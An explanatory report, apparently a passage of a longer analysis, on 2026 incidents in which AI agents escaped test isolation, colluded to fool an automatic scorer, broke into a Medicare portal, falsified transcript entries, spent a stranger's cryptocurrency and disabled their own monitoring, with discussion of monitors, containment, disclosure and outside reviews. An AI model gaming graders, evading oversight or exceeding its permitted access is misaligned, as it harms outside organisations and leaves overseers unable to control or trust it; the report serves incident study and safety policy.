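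OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly, and it now trains models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, it also requires monitoring of their written reasoning during tests and training that involve tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved its monitoring methods with hindsight for the investigation, so this is weak evidence that the monitors would catch unfamiliar failures. The monitors also depend on reasoning that people can read, and the reasoning of OpenAI's next model is harder to read.

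### What METR and Redwood could check

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

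Wijk and colleagues disagree in part with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues say the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, many agents were already sure their task had no solution and believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answer. OpenAI confirms that the scorer did not check this. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that wants to deceive the scorer.

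The investigation covered much less than OpenAI's report. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the researchers. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or whether the planned repairs would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but the researchers state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing apart from the redactions they point out. They took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

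The evidence was difficult to use. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had lied about the results. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts as small experiments, and a log is not good evidence if the system it describes can alter it.

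### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI gave an internal agent the harmless task of researching medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened early on 19 June 2026, Australian time.

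Nobody stopped the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of old records that followed the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency read the message about 36 hours later and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

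OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to personal information or patient records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may have affected three other government systems. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but it later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). The agency needed to know about the hole in its portal, not why the agent had used it, because anyone else could have used the hole during the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

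The public knows a lot about these delays because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a senator asked for them. These documents mainly cover the official response. As in the Hugging Face case, an agent without the usual safeguards kept going when it could not get what it needed, but the known facts do not explain why it treated breaking in as acceptable.

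### OpenAI's disclosure process

On 16 September 2026, under pressure from outsiders, OpenAI announced a process for publishing such cases. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a long-dormant German website for software developers. OpenAI then admitted that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

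Under OpenAI's disclosure process, any employee can flag a suspected case of *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, although OpenAI may issue an early notice. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can go to senior management.

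The larger investigations will generally be complex cases that involve other organisations, so the short deadlines would probably not have applied to Hugging Face or Medicare, where outsiders most needed to know. The deadlines also don't speed up discovery, which took almost eight of the nearly twelve weeks before Services Australia heard from OpenAI. Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the process is voluntary. OpenAI can therefore still choose not to disclose a case.

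By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In one, an agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency. In another, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission, and the automatic grader marked some of the resulting answers as correct. Later that month, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring and said it had no "satisfying explanation" (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

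### Did any fix work without a known cause?

| | Cruise | GPT-4o | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did anyone notice? | The collision was obvious; California heard of the dragging from another agency | Users complained | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI missed earlier signs | OpenAI found it in old records, almost eight weeks later |
| How did it stop? | California suspended the permits | OpenAI restored the previous version | Hugging Face contained the attack; OpenAI ended the tests | Nobody intervened at the time |
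| What was the cause? | The software misjudged the collision | Probably a training signal based on users' ratings | Impossible tasks and missing safeguards; probably also rewards for cheating | Only partly known |
| What changed? | Software in 950 cars | Tests for flattery, which can block a release | Isolation, monitoring, training and rules for stopping tests | No live internet access during training and testing |
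| Did an outsider check? | Yes: regulators, prosecutors and hired engineers | No | The agents' behaviour, but not its origin in training or the repairs | The agency confirmed the weakness, not the agent's reasons |

OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o before publishing any cause, which worked because the old version had never had the new fault. Ending the tests on 20 July also worked without a full explanation, because OpenAI again stopped using what had failed.

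The repair of 5 July is the clearest counterexample. OpenAI wanted to keep testing, so it closed the routes it knew about. It knew how the agents had got out but had not grasped that they were working together or why they kept trying, and they found another way out almost at once. Boeing's steel box works because heat and smoke, unlike the agents, do not look for a way round it. Containment of a system that searches for gaps has to cover routes that nobody has found yet, so knowing what the system is trying to do helps a great deal.

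This supports the critics who say that an operator needs to know the cause of a failure before restarting a system, but it is one case, and a stronger barrier might have held. It also shows that a company can need to know a particular kind of cause. Engineers correctly attributed the July breach to a software fault, but that explanation did not help enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

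### Did similar failures recur?

Failures clearly recurred within OpenAI before August 2026. Agents exchanged forbidden messages in May, June and July, and the Medicare breach happened in the same period. It is harder to tell whether the changes made since then have worked. Most of the 19 published cases happened before the changes, so they do not show that the changes failed. But cases from June often took two or three months to come to light, so a short list for the autumn would not show success either. A fair comparison would need the number of serious cases per million runs before and after August, found with the same monitors.

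Similar failures happened elsewhere, for different reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

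In each of these incidents, someone gave a capable model a hacking task without its usual safeguards, and the barrier around the model was weaker than they thought or did not exist. No single technical repair would have prevented all of the incidents. A developer that reads only its own incident reports could easily conclude that its problem was one faulty service or one wrong setting.

### Which accounts could outsiders verify?

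Outsiders could usually verify the damage. Hugging Face had its own logs, and Services Australia could test its own portal. The causes were mostly inside the developer, and outsiders saw only what it showed them. Cruise is the exception, because regulators could demand the video, withdraw the permits and punish a false report. But the account they first received was incomplete, and they needed a second source to discover that.

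Outside review can help a company find incidents even when the reviewer finds none. Anthropic found three of its four incidents in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth while assembling transcripts for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

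METR has also reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. Anthropic claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

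In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree as their best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their argument therefore does not cover more capable models, which could be dangerous even with the same training and safeguards.

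They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If a test would probably give the same result for a safe model and a dangerous one, a company can learn little from it about which one it has. Better methods for reading a model's internal workings might eventually provide the missing evidence.

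The review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. Examples found only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A later review of another section, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), used extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
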